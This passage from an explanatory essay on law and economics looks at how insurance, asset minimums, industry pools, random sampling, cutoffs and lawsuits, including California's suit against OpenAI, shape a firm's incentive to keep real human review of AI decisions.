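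The effect on their caution depends on whether the insurer can see what they do. If it can, cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $500 in premium, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance. If it can't, they get no discount for being careful and have less of their own money at risk.

Suppose the law required the invented firm to insure the full $500 million. An insurer that had tested the reviewer would expect to pay $1.19 million a year less with the reviewer than without, so a fair discount would easily cover the $500,000 in wages. But if the insurer charged the same price either way, the firm would drop the reviewer, and its own $40 million would no longer be at risk. In his earlier paper, Shavell observed that insurers can verify a safety device much more easily than the quality of a utility's operator training. Good human review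 is more like the training, so compulsory insurance could easily reward review that exists in name only.

The firm couldn't buy this policy today, because the largest specialist AI policies have limits of about $50 million. The law could instead require firms to hold minimum assets, which doesn't reduce their reasons to be careful. But that would exclude some small firms whose work does more good than harm. For this reason, Shavell found that the best minimum is lower than the harm a firm could cause. For the invented firm, $224 million in assets and insurance would be enough to make review worthwhile.

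Insurance for US nuclear reactors is one model for covering larger losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the reactor owners contribute, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about anything beyond that.

A similar pool could cover 100 firms like the invented one. After a disaster, the firm's insurer would pay $10 million and all 100 firms would contribute $4.9 million each, so the victims would receive the full $500 million. But if the pool also protected the firm's other assets, one firm's review would save that firm and its insurer together only about $37,000 a year, less than before. If all 100 firms kept reviewers, each firm and its insurer would together save $1.25 million a year. The firms would therefore have good reason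 to inspect one another, as US nuclear operators do through an industry body they set up after the Three Mile Island accident.

The pool would fail if the firms shared a faulty model. A hundred disasters at once would cost $50 billion, but the firms and their insurers would have pledged only about $1.5 billion. The state would have to pay the rest or leave the victims without compensation. To cover the expected cost of guaranteeing the rest, it would need to charge each firm about $2.4 million a year. If it charged too little or nothing, it would repeat the mistake the US government made with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It would also need to charge less to firms whose reviewers passed a test, or the guarantee would give firms no reason to keep good reviewers.

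### Requiring checks and a way to stop

Regulators can avoid some of these pricing problems by requiring safeguards directly. Shavell lists safety regulation among the remedies for judgment-proof firms, but it works only if the regulator knows which precautions to require.

Regular sampling is one of the cheaper options. At $5 a decision, checking 500 randomly chosen decisions a month would cost $30,000 a year. If a new fault affected 1% of decisions, a month's sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, though the checker would still have to recognize it. If the fault affected one decision in 10,000, the chance would be only 5%. Sampling is therefore useful for finding widespread faults whose harm builds up slowly, but it would be very unlikely to catch a single catastrophic decision.

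A cutoff handles fast failures better than a reviewer does, as in trading. If a cutoff prevented half of the invented firm's disasters for less than $125,000 a year, the firm and its insurer would gain from installing it even if no law required it. So the judgment-proof problem can remove the incentive to hire a $500,000 reviewer and still leave a reason to buy a cheaper safeguard. But a regulator would have to require a cutoff that made disasters smaller without preventing any.

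The people in charge of a cutoff also need to be allowed some unnecessary stops. An employee who faces discipline for every needless stop will tend to wait for more evidence, and a fast failure may leave no time to collect it. Stopping is riskier in a hospital than on a trading desk, because some patients need an answer immediately.

A pending lawsuit could show whether existing law lets a state demand better monitoring. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which concerns interference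 with rights a community shares.

The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, along with restitution and any profits from them. It also wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. The total depends on how the court counts violations, since 1,000 would cost the defendants $5 million together and a million would cost them $5 billion. The orders could matter more for oversight than the money, because a court can order a company to fix its monitoring before a disaster that the company could never pay for.
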